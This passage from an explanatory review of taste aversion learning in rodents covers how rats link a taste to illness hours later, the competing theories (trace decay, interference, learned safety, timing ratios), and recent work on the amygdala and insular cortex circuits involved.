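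The evidence for the complete pattern thus comes largely from two research groups, a narrow base for a textbook result. The illness half of the pattern has broader support. Larsen and Hyde, as well as Schachtman and colleagues, used quite different procedures in other laboratories and found that rats readily blame illness on a taste and do not blame it on a sound.

### Which of several tastes gets the blame?

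Even with a bias towards taste, a rat that has eaten or drunk more than one thing before falling ill still has to select which taste to blame. One guide is novelty. In 1967 Revusky and Bedarf made rats ill after they had consumed both a familiar food and an unfamiliar one, and the rats formed a much stronger aversion to the unfamiliar one. Kalat and Rozin cite this study and two later ones as evidence that rats can blame a new taste even when they encountered a familiar one closer to the illness.

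A taste becomes familiar after very little experience. Kalat and Rozin let some rats drink a sugar solution for 20 minutes on one day or on each of three days, while others had only water. Later, all the rats drank the sugar solution for two and a half minutes and received lithium half an hour after it was offered. At the test, rats that had drunk the solution before the poisoning day drank more of it than rats that had not. One earlier drink reduced the aversion about as much as three. With casein hydrolysate, one earlier drink reduced it about as much as seven, and a single drink three weeks before the poisoning had about the same effect as one the day before.

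Animals learn more slowly about a cue they have already met without consequence. This effect is called *latent inhibition*, and it also occurs with lights and sounds. Kalat and Rozin propose that it occurred here because the rats had learned that the taste was safe.

Novelty helps animals link a taste to illness, but it isn't essential. Garcia lists aversions to familiar drinks in rats, familiar prey in coyotes and hawks, and familiar foods in children. Animals that are ill for a long time often even come to prefer new foods, which makes sense if the cause is more likely to be something in their usual diet than something they have never eaten.

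Rats also blame some new tastes more than others. In a 1970 study, Kalat and Rozin gave rats two unfamiliar solutions one after the other and then poisoned them. The rats developed a stronger aversion to some solutions even when they had drunk those first. Kalat and Rozin called this property of a solution "salience", which roughly means how noticeable or distinctive its taste is to the rat. Like novelty, salience could outweigh closeness in time to the illness.

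Salience is harder to measure than novelty, because an experimenter can control whether a rat has tasted something before but cannot directly observe how striking the rat finds it. If the only evidence that a taste is salient is that rats readily learn to avoid it, then salience describes the result without explaining it. The concept is more useful if it predicts a new result, for example that the taste producing the stronger aversion on its own will also get more of the blame when a rat drinks two tastes together. Some apparent differences in salience may also be differences in novelty, since one unfamiliar solution may resemble the rat's ordinary food more than another does.

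How consistently illness follows a flavour may also matter. In Larsen and Hyde's clicker groups, the flavour was the same every day and illness followed it half the time. The rats kept drinking it. Those injected during the session drank less at first but then levelled off, and those injected 45 minutes after the session did not cut back. Larsen and Hyde suggest that this tolerance would stop rats from giving up a harmless food after a coincidental illness.

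That may be right, but the result is surprising, because the order of days was reversed for half of the rats in each group. About half of them must therefore have fallen ill after their first taste of the flavour, and one such pairing is often enough to produce an aversion. The rats also had nothing else to drink during the session, so thirst may have hidden a weak aversion. The safe days would also have made the taste harder to link to illness, as even one harmless drink does.

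## What lets the association form after hours?

An explanation must account for both why rats can learn over long delays and why the learning weakens as the delay grows. If lingering aftertastes don't explain this, four explanations remain. The memory of a taste may fade unusually slowly. There may be few other events between the taste and the illness that the rat could link to the illness. The rat may gradually learn that the taste was harmless. Or a few hours may be a short delay relative to the long time between illnesses.

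### Does the memory fade?

The traditional explanation is *trace decay*. On this view, a taste leaves a trace in the brain that weakens with time, and illness can be linked only to what remains, so rats learn less after a long delay. The traces of lights and sounds would fade within seconds or minutes, while those of tastes would last for hours, perhaps because poisons take time to act.

But rats remember a taste for much longer than the few hours in which they can link it to illness. Kalat and Rozin point out that after a single drink of a solution, rats were still slower to link its taste to illness three weeks later.

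Kwok and Boakes also cite evidence against a possible version of trace decay in which a taste leaves two memories: a lasting record that it is familiar and a shorter-lived trace that can form new associations. If that trace lasted for hours, a second taste should become associated with it as easily as an illness does. Experimenters have tested this by giving rats one taste and then another, and later making them ill after the second taste alone. The rats then avoid the first taste only if the two originally came within a few seconds of each other. Taste traces may therefore fade almost as fast as any others.

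In 1972 Rozin and Ree anaesthetised rats between the taste and the poison, and the rats learned across even longer delays than usual. This is another reason to doubt that the trace simply fades with time. If it did, it should have kept fading while the rats were unconscious. The anaesthetic might have slowed the fading, but it also kept the rats from experiencing or learning anything during the delay, which is what matters according to two of the other explanations.

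### Do other events compete for the blame?

In 1971 Sam Revusky proposed that a longer delay weakens the association only because it gives more events a chance to become linked to the taste or to the illness. These links interfere with the one between taste and illness, an effect he called *concurrent interference*. An event interferes more if it is more noticeable or more "relevant" to the outcome. For illness, relevant events are mostly those involving food. Events during the delay also interfere more than events before the taste or after the illness.

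Selective association therefore makes long delays possible. When the outcome is a shock, the rat could link it to almost anything it has just seen or heard, so even a short delay adds strong competing cues. A rat waiting in its cage for several hours sees and hears a great deal, but it tastes little that is new. If nothing relevant happens in that time, the last new taste is still the best candidate for the cause when the nausea starts.

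Revusky tested the idea by adding a relevant event. Rats drank 2 ml of saccharin solution, then got either vinegar or water 15 minutes later, and received a strong dose of lithium 75 minutes after the saccharin. Two days later they could choose between saccharin and coffee. The rats that had drunk vinegar were less averse to saccharin, and stronger vinegar reduced the aversion more. This effect is now called *serial overshadowing* because the rival cue and the target cue come at different times.

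Revusky also suggested that an event interferes less if it happens in a different place. He argued that Lett's rats could learn which way to turn in a maze despite a delay because they waited in their home cages, where events didn't compete with those in the maze. *Place of delay and interference in long delay learning* describes a 1975 experiment in which Lett left rats in the chosen arm for 0, 15 or 60 seconds of a two-minute delay. The longer they stayed there, the worse they learned. In the thesis's own experiment, rats that waited in a separate box resembling the start box did better than those that waited in the start box and worse than those that waited at home. Both results fit the theory, but marking could also explain Lett's. If a rat stayed in the arm for a minute, the experimenter picked it up a minute after its choice, so the handling was less likely to draw attention to that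 choice.

Kalat and Rozin thought Revusky's theory was probably right in part but could not be the whole explanation. If only relevant rivals matter, a rat that tastes nothing during the delay should learn however long the delay is. But in their experiments, learning still weakened with time when no tastes were available. Sights and sounds might have interfered, since they are not completely irrelevant, but Kalat and Rozin had found that even three new and distinctive solutions interfered relatively little. Newborn rats are also a problem for the theory, because they show the selectivity but cannot learn over long delays.

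The theory also risks explaining too much, because something always happens during a delay, and its supporters can attribute any weakening of the aversion to interference without saying what interfered. Domjan made this complaint in 1985, and Kwok and Boakes accept that it had merit. They have since suggested some possible sources of interference, such as the ordinary dry food that laboratory rats usually have available during the delay. This food is very familiar, but it may still interfere slightly each time the rats eat it. In 2015 they were testing whether removing it strengthens the aversion, and were apparently the first to do so.

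### Does the rat learn that the taste was safe?

Kalat and Rozin proposed that a rat treats a new taste as possibly dangerous and gradually learns that it is safe as hours pass without illness. This would explain why the aversion is weaker the later the illness comes. On this account, rats can learn taste aversions over long delays because they learn slowly that a taste is safe.

They devised a test for which this *learned safety* theory and trace decay predict different results. One group of rats drank a new solution for two and a half minutes and received poison half an hour after the drink began. A second group did the same but had also drunk the solution for ten minutes, three and a half hours before the later drink. Under trace decay, the later drink should refresh the memory, so the second group's aversion should be at least as strong as the first's. It should be weaker under learned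 safety, because the aversion depends on the time since the rats first tasted the solution. Two other groups drank the solution only once, one group 4 hours before the poison and the other 24 hours before.

Kalat and Rozin ran the test twice with casein hydrolysate, once with sucrose, and once with salt water at shorter delays, using 8 to 14 rats per group. Each time, the rats that drank twice had a weaker aversion than those that had only the later drink, and did not differ reliably from those that had only the earlier drink. In the first run, the median amount of casein hydrolysate consumed afterwards was 7.5 ml for rats that drank twice, 5.75 ml for those poisoned 4 hours after a single drink, and 17 ml for those poisoned after 24 hours.

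This is strong evidence against simple trace decay. It is weaker evidence that animals gradually learn over several hours that a drink is safe, because one drink is enough to produce latent inhibition, so the extra drink could have had its effect immediately. An experiment has to vary the gap between the two drinks to show that the hours mattered.

*Effects of proximal unconditioned stimulus preexposure on ingestional aversions* (Domjan, 1978) reports a 1977 experiment in which Best and Gemberling varied the gap between an earlier drink of a taste and the pairing of that taste with illness. If animals learn that a taste is safe as time passes without illness, the earlier drink should weaken the aversion more as the gap gets longer, until the effect levels off. Instead, the drink weakened the aversion most when the gap was about four hours, and less when it was shorter or longer. Kalat and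 Rozin's gap of three and a half hours was close to this peak, so their result may partly reflect a temporary effect of repeating a taste.

One explanation draws on Allan Wagner's 1976 theory of short-term memory. In this theory, an animal learns about an event by rehearsing it in short-term memory, and it rehearses a repeated event less if the earlier occurrence is still in that memory. The first drink would therefore make the second one less effective for a while. On its own, this predicts the most interference at the shortest gaps, but there the first drink is also close enough to the illness to become linked to it directly, which could hide the interference. An effect that peaks at four hours would also require the memory to last longer than "short-term" usually means.

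Domjan found a similar pattern after repeating the illness instead of the taste. Rats drank concentrated saccharin half an hour after a lithium injection, a procedure that can produce an aversion even though the injection comes first. An extra injection weakened the aversion when given 105 minutes before the usual one, but not when given 30 minutes, 70 minutes or three days before. Learned safety cannot explain this result, because a rat that has just been made ill has no reason to conclude that illness is safe. Domjan concluded that repetition probably weakens learning whether the taste or the illness is repeated.

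"Safety" may also be the wrong name for what rats learn about the taste. In a 1971 study of latent inhibition that Kalat and Rozin discuss, Rescorla found that animals were slow to learn that a familiar cue predicted either shock or its absence. They seemed to have learned that the cue predicted nothing and could be ignored. Kalat and Rozin allowed that the same might be true of tastes, and Kalat later wrote of "learned noncorrelation". Kalat and Rozin also admitted that their theory did not yet explain why some tastes are easier to associate with illness than others, or why a competing taste reduces an aversion.

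Learned safety may still account for part of the delay gradient. In *Effects of CS amount on conditioned taste aversion at different CS-US intervals*, Deutsch (1978) gave rats either 1 ml or 10 ml of saccharin and injected lithium 30 minutes, 3 hours or 9 hours after they started drinking. At 3 and 9 hours, the rats that had drunk more saccharin had a weaker aversion to it, even though the larger drink took about 23 minutes on average, so it ended closer to the illness and should have left a fresher trace. At 30 minutes, the amount made no reliable difference.

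Deutsch suggested that trace decay matters most at short delays and learned safety at long ones. Each group had only five rats. Rats that never became ill also drank more saccharin at the test if they had drunk the larger amount earlier, so a general loss of caution about the taste could explain some of the difference at the longer delays. Deutsch treated that loss as further support for learned safety, but it would increase drinking whether or not it changed what the rats learned from the illness.

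More recent evidence also suggests that different processes may operate at different delays. In *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association*, rats learned to avoid saccharin when lithium followed it by up to 8 hours, but not by 20 hours. The results fell into two clusters, one for delays of 1 to 3 hours and one for 4 to 8 hours. These clusters fit the general idea of two processes better than they fit Deutsch's version, which puts the change somewhere between 30 minutes and 3 hours.

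### What happens when something comes in between?

Kwok and Boakes, at the University of Sydney, returned to Revusky's theory to find out which events interfere. In their usual procedure, thirsty rats first get used to drinking water in special chambers. One day they drink 8% sucrose there for five minutes, go back to their home cages, and receive lithium 65 minutes after the sucrose. The experimenters vary what happens between the sucrose and the lithium. If the rats later drink more sucrose than controls do, that event has interfered.

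The main interfering taste was a weak hydrochloric acid solution, which is sour. In *Timing of interfering events in one-trial serial overshadowing of a taste aversion*, Kwok, Harris and Boakes (2016) gave it to one group of eight rats 10 minutes after the sucrose and to another group 50 minutes after it. Control rats drank water instead. The acid weakened the aversion to sucrose in both groups, but more when it came late, just before the illness. The late group also developed the stronger aversion to the sour taste, as if those rats attributed more of the illness to the acid and less to the sucrose.

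Two earlier studies had found the same effect of timing. In 1985 Cannon and colleagues gave rats coffee at different times between saccharin and lithium, and the coffee interfered most when it was given closest to the lithium. In 1988 Kaye and colleagues gave rats vinegar and made them ill four hours later. Sucrose interfered if the rats drank it three and a half hours after the vinegar, but not if they drank it right after. These results count against the idea that a second taste disrupts the memory of the first while that memory is still forming, because an earlier second taste should then interfere more.

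Even an event unrelated to food interfered if it came late enough. Kwok and colleagues put a fourth group of rats in an unfamiliar steel cage for five minutes, immediately before the injection. These rats had a weaker aversion to sucrose than the controls, though the sour drink had a larger effect. In earlier experiments, putting rats in a new cage ten minutes before or after the sucrose had interfered only after two pairings with illness. A further experiment confirmed that the cage had to be new to the rats and come immediately before the injection.

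Rats do not completely ignore events between a meal and an illness, even those that involve no taste. The Psychonomic Society's *Why does your tummy hurt* describes a 2016 study in which Sezen Kislal and David Blizard made mice ill after they drank plain water from an unfamiliar-looking tube. The mice came to avoid the tube, even when the illness began 30 minutes after they drank. With that delay, the aversion took two pairings to appear and was gone two weeks later. Kislal and Blizard suspect that Garcia's first rats were avoiding the plastic bottles themselves, not a plastic taste in the water.

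Familiarity reduces interference, as Revusky had found. The sour drink interfered less if the rats had tasted it on the two days before the sucrose. If they had tasted it ten days earlier and had drunk only water in the chambers since, it interfered as much as a new taste. This is hard to reconcile with Kalat and Rozin's finding that one drink protects a taste for at least three weeks, although the solutions and procedures differed.

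Place also matters, as Revusky had guessed without evidence from taste aversions. The sour drink interfered more when the rats drank it in the same chamber as the sucrose than in a different one. Kwok and Boakes suggest that drinking sucrose in that chamber led the rats to expect it there, so the sour taste surprised them more.

Perhaps their most unusual finding is that a reminder of another food can interfere with learning the aversion. They gave some thirsty rats an almond flavour mixed with the sour solution in two sessions, so that almond would later remind them of sourness. Other rats had the almond and the sour solution in separate sessions. All the rats then drank sucrose, were given almond-flavoured water 35 minutes later, and received lithium 55 minutes after the sucrose. The rats that had drunk the mixture had a weaker aversion to sucrose. Experiments that used vanilla, or a place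 where rats had previously drunk the sour solution, gave similar results.

If this is right, a smell or sound in the home cage could interfere by bringing food to mind, which would help explain why learning weakens over a delay even when the animal tastes nothing else during it. But after six sessions with the almond and sour mixture instead of two, the result reversed, and almond made the aversion to sucrose stronger. Kwok and Boakes suggest that almond had by then become unpleasant itself. Earlier findings gave some support to the idea that a reminder works better after fewer pairings, but the explanation for the reversal came after the result.

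Interference could also be a failure to show a learned aversion. The rat may fully associate both drinks with illness, but its aversion to sucrose looks weak beside its aversion to the sour drink. If so, removing the aversion to the sour drink should make the rat avoid sucrose more. Kwok and Boakes repeatedly gave rats the sour drink without illness until they no longer avoided it, but their aversion to sucrose did not become stronger. Schachtman, Kasprow and colleagues had found the same with other flavours in *Extinction of the overshadowing CS after overshadowing in conditioned taste aversion*. The rats had apparently learned less about the target taste in the first place.

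### How the competition might work

To explain these results, Kwok and Boakes use a rule that Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972. It assumes that the cues before an outcome compete for a limited amount of learning. Each cue has a strength V, which starts at 0 and measures how strongly the animal expects the outcome because of that cue. Each time the outcome occurs, the strength of every cue present changes by

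change in V = a(1 − sum of V)

Here *a* is the learning rate for that cue, 1 is the maximum associative strength the outcome can support, and the sum covers all the cues present. The term in brackets measures surprise. It is zero when the cues together already predict the outcome fully, and the animal then learns nothing new about any of them.

This seems unable to explain interference after a single illness. On the first occasion every V is 0, so the sum is 0 whether there is one cue or several, and a rival can't reduce what the rat learns about the target. Kwok and Boakes avoid this problem by assuming that one illness consists of several bouts of nausea, each counting as a separate occasion. The first bout activates memories of recent events, especially food, and these become linked to the nausea. Experiments have found that illness reactivates neurons that code an earlier taste. The memories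 of food last into the next bout, while most of the others do not. By then the rat partly expects the nausea, so there is less left to learn.

Suppose a rat has two bouts of illness and the learning rate for sucrose is 0.4. If sucrose is the only relevant event, its strength rises to 0.4 in the first bout, then gains 0.4 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.24 in the second, ending at 0.64. If the rat also has a sour drink with the same learning rate before each bout, each drink has a strength of 0.4 after the first bout, for a sum of 0.8. Sucrose then gains only 0.4 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.08 in the second bout and ends at 0.48. If the sour drink's learning rate is 0.6 instead, the sum reaches 1 after the first bout, so the two drinks fully predict the second bout and sucrose stays at 0.4.

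| Events before the illness | Sucrose after first bout | Sum of V after first bout | Sucrose after second bout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sucrose alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Sucrose and an equal rival | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Sucrose and a stronger rival | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The same arithmetic shows that minor events, such as eating ordinary food or being handled, could add up. Suppose four of them each gain a strength of 0.05 in the first bout, and the rat still remembers them in the second. The total strength, including that of sucrose, is then 0.6, and sucrose ends at 0.56, compared with 0.64 alone. A longer delay would contain more such events, which could produce a delay gradient even if the memory of the taste did not fade.

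Kwok and Boakes say that a late rival gains more strength in the first bout, and so interferes more, because fewer minor events separate it from the illness. But the rule cannot produce that difference by itself, since no cue limits any other in the first bout. Kwok and Boakes have to assume that a recent drink is easier to link to the illness from the start, perhaps because the nausea activates a stronger memory of it. That assumption brings back something like a fading trace, or at least a memory that becomes harder to activate as other events accumulate. They call their account speculative. The rule also assumes the bias towards food without explaining why food should have a higher learning rate than a steel cage.

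### Is an hour a long time?

In *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, Gallistel (2025) rejects both fading traces and the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The rule updates associative strengths after every trial, even when nothing happens, but real time is not divided into trials. For an experiment with randomly timed shocks, Rescorla and Wagner had to divide the session into imaginary two-minute trials. Shorter trials would have added more trials without a shock and changed the result. A similar problem affects the bouts of nausea. With three bouts instead of two, a lone taste would reach a strength of 0.78 and a taste with an equal rival would reach about 0.50, so the predicted amount of interference depends on how many bouts the theorist assumes.

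Gallistel argues that animals record when events happened and compare intervals. In his account, learning depends on how short the interval between cue and outcome is relative to the usual time between outcomes. Suppose a rat spends six hours in a chamber, then hears a noise and receives a shock one second later. Six hours is 21,600 seconds, so shocks come 21,600 times as often during the noise as in the chamber overall. Gallistel calls this ratio the cue's *informativeness*. When it is that high, one shock is enough to make coincidence an unlikely explanation.

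The same reasoning applies to illness. A laboratory rat has usually lived for months without nausea when an experimenter first makes it ill, so a few hours between the taste and the nausea is short by comparison. If the rat has gone three months (about 2,160 hours) without illness, a six-hour delay gives a ratio of 360. Learning should depend only on this ratio and not on the absolute length of the delay, a property called *time-scale invariance*. A longer delay makes the ratio smaller, so learning should weaken as the delay grows, which is the delay gradient.

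Experiments on reward spacing support the importance of ratios. Gallistel discusses data from Burke and colleagues on thirsty mice that learned to expect water after a signal. When the informativeness was 60, the typical mouse needed 92 rewards to learn. When the rewards came about ten times further apart, the informativeness rose to 600 and the typical mouse needed only 8.5. Both groups therefore took roughly the same total time to learn. An outcome as rare as illness should produce very rapid learning.

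Gallistel and Shahan tested whether rats can also look back over a long delay after a reward. They kept rats in a chamber for a long time without food, then introduced a lever. A press produced food after 2 minutes in one experiment and after 16 minutes in another, and further presses during the delay had no effect. Each rat had a partner that received food at the same times regardless of what it did. After the first reward, the rat whose press had produced the food usually pressed faster than its partner. This suggests that the limit of about a minute usually found in other kinds of learning arises partly because experiments give rewards frequently. A delay of 16 minutes is closer to those in taste aversion learning, though still much shorter.

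The theory gives a plausible limit on the delay for taste aversions. In Gallistel's account, typical pigeons and rats learn from a single reward when the informativeness is in the low hundreds. At a value of 250, a rat that has gone three months without illness should be able to learn in one trial across a delay of eight to nine hours, which is within the observed range. The agreement may be a coincidence, because Burke's mice would have needed an informativeness of about 5,000. Comparing rats of different ages would be a clearer test, because a rat that has gone twice as long without illness should tolerate twice the delay. Rats that have recently been ill should do worse. Some of Kalat and Rozin's rats had already been ill two or three times, but their results went in the same direction as the others', although the differences were not always reliable.

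The anaesthesia result is harder to explain this way, because anaesthesia does not change the time between the taste and the illness. The theory could explain it if the rats' sense of time slowed or stopped while they were unconscious. The theory also needs some rule for competition, since a sour drink in between does not change the interval between sucrose and illness. And timing alone cannot explain which events rats associate with illness. Kwok and colleagues' rats entered the new steel cage minutes before the lithium injection, so by this measure the cage was a better predictor of illness than anything they had drunk earlier, but it interfered with the sucrose aversion less than the sour drink did.

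## How does the brain connect illness to an earlier meal?

Taste signals reach the brain almost at once, but the nausea may not start for hours. The brain must therefore keep some physical record of the taste that signals from the gut can reach later. Recent research on rats and mice has looked for where those signals meet the record and what preserves it until they arrive.

### Two pathways into the amygdala

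*CGRP neurons and the neural circuitry underlying conditioned taste aversion* (Chen, 2019) describes both routes in rodents. Taste signals travel along nerves from the tongue and palate to the nucleus of the solitary tract, a relay in the lower brainstem. They continue to the parabrachial nucleus, higher in the brainstem, and then through the thalamus to the insular cortex, which contains the brain's main taste area. The insular cortex sends them to the basolateral part of the amygdala, a group of small regions deep in the brain that helps animals learn about danger. The basolateral part connects to the central amygdala.

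Signals of gut trouble travel up the vagus nerve to another part of the nucleus of the solitary tract, and from there to the outer part of the parabrachial nucleus. There they reach the *CGRP neurons*, named after calcitonin gene-related peptide, a signalling molecule they make. These neurons connect directly to the central amygdala, which is therefore a likely place for taste and illness signals to meet.

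The two routes partly overlap. *Gustatory thalamic neurons mediate aversive behaviors* (Cao, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that neurons in the taste area of the thalamus also respond to painful events. The insular cortex receives signals from the gut as well as the mouth.

Researchers first tried to locate the learning by damaging parts of the brain. In 1978 Grill and Norgren cut the connections between the brainstem and the forebrain in rats, and the rats could no longer learn taste aversions, so the brainstem alone is not enough. But after a decade of experiments on the forebrain, researchers had found many regions where damage weakened the learning and none where it abolished it. Damage to the parabrachial nucleus disrupted learning more reliably, by impairing taste or blocking the malaise signal, depending on which part they destroyed. *Cortico-amygdala interaction determines the insular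 cortical neurons involved in taste memory retrieval* recounts that switching off the insular cortex impairs both learning an aversion and recalling it later.

Lesions destroy every type of cell in an area, so later researchers targeted the CGRP neurons alone. Chen activated them in mice that had been drinking sucrose, and the mice developed a strong, lasting aversion to it without any poison. After mice had learned an aversion, the taste alone activated these neurons. Mice that could not make CGRP formed weaker aversions after lithium, but activating the neurons directly still gave them a strong one. So the neurons must also use other chemical signals.

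### Following a flavour through the brain

These experiments showed how malaise reaches the amygdala, but not how it becomes linked to a flavour the animal is no longer tasting. In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) studied this by giving mice sweetened grape Kool-Aid. The flavour was new to some mice, while others had already drunk it on four days without becoming ill. About half an hour after the mice drank, the experimenters injected them with lithium chloride. Two days later the mice could choose between the grape drink and water. Those for which the flavour had been new avoided it, and the others still preferred it.

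Rats, too, have more trouble linking familiar tastes to illness, so Zimmerman and colleagues could compare the two groups to look for the brain activity involved in making that link. Both groups had the same drink and the same poison, so any difference between their brains should come from their earlier experience.

To find such differences, Zimmerman and colleagues mapped a protein called FOS, which neurons make after being active. The mapping requires removing the brain, so they used separate mice for each stage: drinking, malaise and the later encounter with the flavour. An automated system counted about 260,000 labelled neurons per brain.

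While the mice drank, the new flavour produced more activity than the familiar one in the insular cortex and parts of the amygdala. The familiar flavour produced more activity in other regions, including the lateral septum, the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. During malaise, activity across the brain shifted towards the pattern associated with the new flavour. Only a network of amygdala regions, especially the central amygdala, responded more strongly at all three stages in mice that had drunk the new flavour.

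Zimmerman and colleagues then replaced the poison with direct stimulation of the CGRP neurons, which they had made sensitive to light. Starting half an hour after the mice drank, they activated these neurons in bursts for 45 minutes. The mice came to avoid the flavour if it was new but not if it was familiar. Because the experimenters controlled the malaise signal, a weaker reaction to the poison can't explain why mice given the familiar flavour didn't avoid it. Stimulating only the endings of the CGRP neurons in the central amygdala also produced an aversion.

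The central amygdala may be a major meeting point, but it is not the only one. Silencing those endings during lithium sickness weakened the learning but did not abolish it, so other connections must contribute, including one to the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a region closely connected to the amygdala.

### Three ways to bridge the gap

FOS maps cannot show whether the same neurons respond to the flavour and later to the malaise. Zimmerman and colleagues considered three possibilities. Neurons that respond to the flavour might stay active until the malaise arrives, or they might fall quiet and become active again when it does. Alternatively, the malaise might activate different neurons, which become part of the brain's response to the flavour only later, as the memory consolidates.

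To tell them apart, the experimenters implanted fine probes and recorded from the same central amygdala neurons throughout, an average of 138 per mouse in the main experiment. The mice could drink a new flavour from one spout and water from another. The experimenters then moved them to a different chamber, so that the place where they drank could not remind them of the flavour. The mice waited there for half an hour before the experimenters activated their CGRP neurons or injected them with lithium.

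The new flavour activated 34% of the recorded neurons, compared with 11% for water. In a separate experiment, a familiar flavour activated 17%. Almost all the neurons became much less active once drinking stopped. When CGRP stimulation began, the neurons that had responded to the flavour became active again, while those that had responded to water, or to neither drink in particular, changed little. The activity closely followed each burst of stimulation, which suggests that the CGRP neurons were driving it directly rather than through a slow change in how the mouse felt.

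| Explanation | What it predicts | What the recordings showed |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting activity | Flavour neurons stay active during the wait | Almost all became much less active after drinking |
| Reactivation | Malaise activates the flavour neurons again | It did, with little effect on other neurons |
| Later recruitment | Malaise activates other neurons, which later respond to the flavour | A stronger response to malaise in other neurons did not predict a stronger response to the flavour later |

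Zimmerman and colleagues also trained a computer program on the neurons' activity during drinking to identify whether a mouse was drinking the flavour, water or neither. They then applied the program to activity recorded after the wait. During bursts of CGRP stimulation, it repeatedly identified the flavour but rarely water, though the mouse had nothing to drink. Lithium had the same effect, unless the experimenters had destroyed the CGRP neurons beforehand. Mice without these neurons also learned less well.

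Two days later, the flavour neurons that had responded most to CGRP stimulation responded more strongly to the flavour than before. Flavour neurons that had responded weakly or not at all to the stimulation changed little. These results are consistent with reactivation strengthening the memory, and with the proposal that nausea brings back memories of recent food.

But reactivation has so far only been shown to correlate with learning. Destroying the CGRP neurons abolished the selective reactivation and weakened the learning, but it also disrupted the malaise signal, so the learning might have weakened for another reason. A stricter test would leave that signal intact and prevent only the flavour neurons from responding to it. The Transmitter's *‘It must be something I ate’ is hard-wired into the brain*, a news article about the study, reported that the group was investigating whether the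 link is causal.

The recordings also compared a flavour only with water, so they do not show whether malaise reactivates the right neurons when an animal has had two new flavours, as it might in a varied meal. Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge this. Researchers could test the theory by recording from these neurons while repeating the experiment in which a late sour drink weakened the aversion to sucrose. If the theory is right, malaise should reactivate the neurons for the sour taste more strongly than those for sucrose.

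### What happens when a flavour becomes familiar?

Novelty seems to matter as soon as an animal drinks. A new flavour activates about twice as many central amygdala neurons as a familiar one, so there are more neurons for malaise to reactivate. The lateral septum, which responded most strongly to the familiar flavour, may help limit the amygdala's response. When Zimmerman and colleagues artificially activated the septum while mice drank a new flavour, the amygdala responded less and the mice did not learn an aversion, as if the flavour were familiar.

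They also followed individual neurons while a flavour became familiar without any illness. Fewer neurons responded to the flavour, and those that still did responded more weakly. Neurons that had at first preferred water began to respond more to the flavour. The overall pattern of activity for the flavour became almost the same as for water.

By contrast, the pattern for the flavour stayed stable after malaise, so malaise may preserve a distinct response that would otherwise disappear. In mice without CGRP neurons, the flavour neurons' responses weakened even though the mice had received lithium.

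This gives latent inhibition a possible physical basis in the amygdala. It does not show whether the animal learns that the flavour is safe or only that it predicts nothing, because either could make the response fade. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a safety signal from the gut might reactivate flavour neurons, much as malaise does, and weaken their response.

### What keeps the neurons ready?

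The neuroscientist Timothy Behrens, who was not involved in the study, told The Transmitter that if the flavour neurons fall quiet within minutes, something else must mark them until the illness arrives. Researchers call such a mark an *eligibility trace*, a temporary change that an event leaves in a cell and that allows a later outcome to alter that cell.

Zimmerman and colleagues suspected that an enzyme called protein kinase A helps link a flavour to later illness, because it can start a chain of reactions that makes neurons more excitable. Using a fluorescent sensor in the central amygdala, they found that a new flavour strongly increased the enzyme's activity and a familiar one hardly did. However, the increase lasted only tens of seconds, while the delay between flavour and illness was half an hour. Later steps in the chain, including changes in which genes are active, presumably last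 longer, but the researchers did not measure them in this experiment. The sensor also measured the area as a whole, so it is unclear whether the change was confined to the flavour neurons.

The mark might also come from the CGRP neurons themselves. Jarvie, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety*, recorded from these neurons in mice and found two largely separate groups. About a fifth of the neurons became active within seconds when the mice licked a liquid food, 43% responded to lithium, and only 4% responded to both.

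Jarvie and colleagues then silenced the CGRP neurons while mice drank a new sweet solution, and stopped silencing them before injecting lithium. The mice did not develop an aversion, even though their malaise signal should have been normal. They had drunk as much as the other mice the first time, so the result was not due to tasting less of the solution. Jarvie and colleagues suggest that CGRP activity during drinking may mark neurons in the central amygdala for later reactivation. This activity cannot be what distinguishes new flavours from old ones, though, because familiar foods also activated the CGRP neurons. The mice received lithium straight after the drinking session, so the experiment did not test how long such a mark could last.

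The mark may depend on acetylcholine, a chemical that can change how readily neurons respond to other signals. Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026) found in *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning* that some parabrachial neurons release acetylcholine in the central amygdala, both when mice drink something new and when they later feel ill. These neurons overlap with the CGRP neurons. In slices of brain tissue, acetylcholine made central amygdala neurons respond more strongly to glutamate, the brain's main excitatory signal, and the effect lasted long enough to be relevant to this kind of learning. Reducing how much acetylcholine the parabrachial neurons supplied impaired the learning.

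This is the most direct evidence so far for a signal in the amygdala that could span the delay between meal and illness. But acetylcholine affected central amygdala neurons widely, so it does not by itself explain why malaise reactivates only the neurons that responded to the flavour. Perhaps malaise can reactivate a neuron only if acetylcholine reached it while the flavour was activating it.

### A trace in the insular cortex

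Half an hour is short compared with the delays that rats can bridge, and Zimmerman and colleagues did not test longer ones. The best evidence about what happens over several hours comes from the insular cortex. *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association*, the study of rats whose aversions fell into two clusters by delay, measured the enzyme CaMKII there. CaMKII can switch itself into a lasting active form, so it could plausibly store a trace. The insular cortex contained more of the active form half an hour, one hour and three hours after rats first tasted saccharin, but not after five or eight hours.

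The experimenters then injected drugs into the insular cortex at different times between the taste and the lithium. One drug blocked CaMKII, and another blocked AMPA receptors. Neurons use these receptors to receive glutamate signals, and the receptors became more common in the insular cortex after a new taste.

| What the drug blocked | Injection, time after taste | Lithium, time after taste | Effect on the aversion |
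|---|---|---|---|
| CaMKII | 25 minutes | 3 hours | Weaker |
| CaMKII | 2 hours | 3 hours | No significant effect |
| CaMKII | 25 minutes | 5 hours | Weaker |
| CaMKII | 4 hours | 5 hours | No effect |
| AMPA receptors | 1 hour | 3 hours | Weaker |
| AMPA receptors | 2 hours | 3 hours | Weaker |
| AMPA receptors | 1 hour | 5 hours | Weaker |
| AMPA receptors | 4 hours | 5 hours | No effect |

The enzyme seems to help set up the trace, and the receptors seem to maintain it for about three hours. The AMPA drug's effect depended on the age of the taste memory. Two of the groups received the drug exactly one hour before the lithium, and it weakened learning in the group that had tasted saccharin two hours earlier but had no effect when the taste was four hours old. If the drug had simply still been active when the lithium arrived and blocked the malaise signal, it should have weakened learning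 in both groups.

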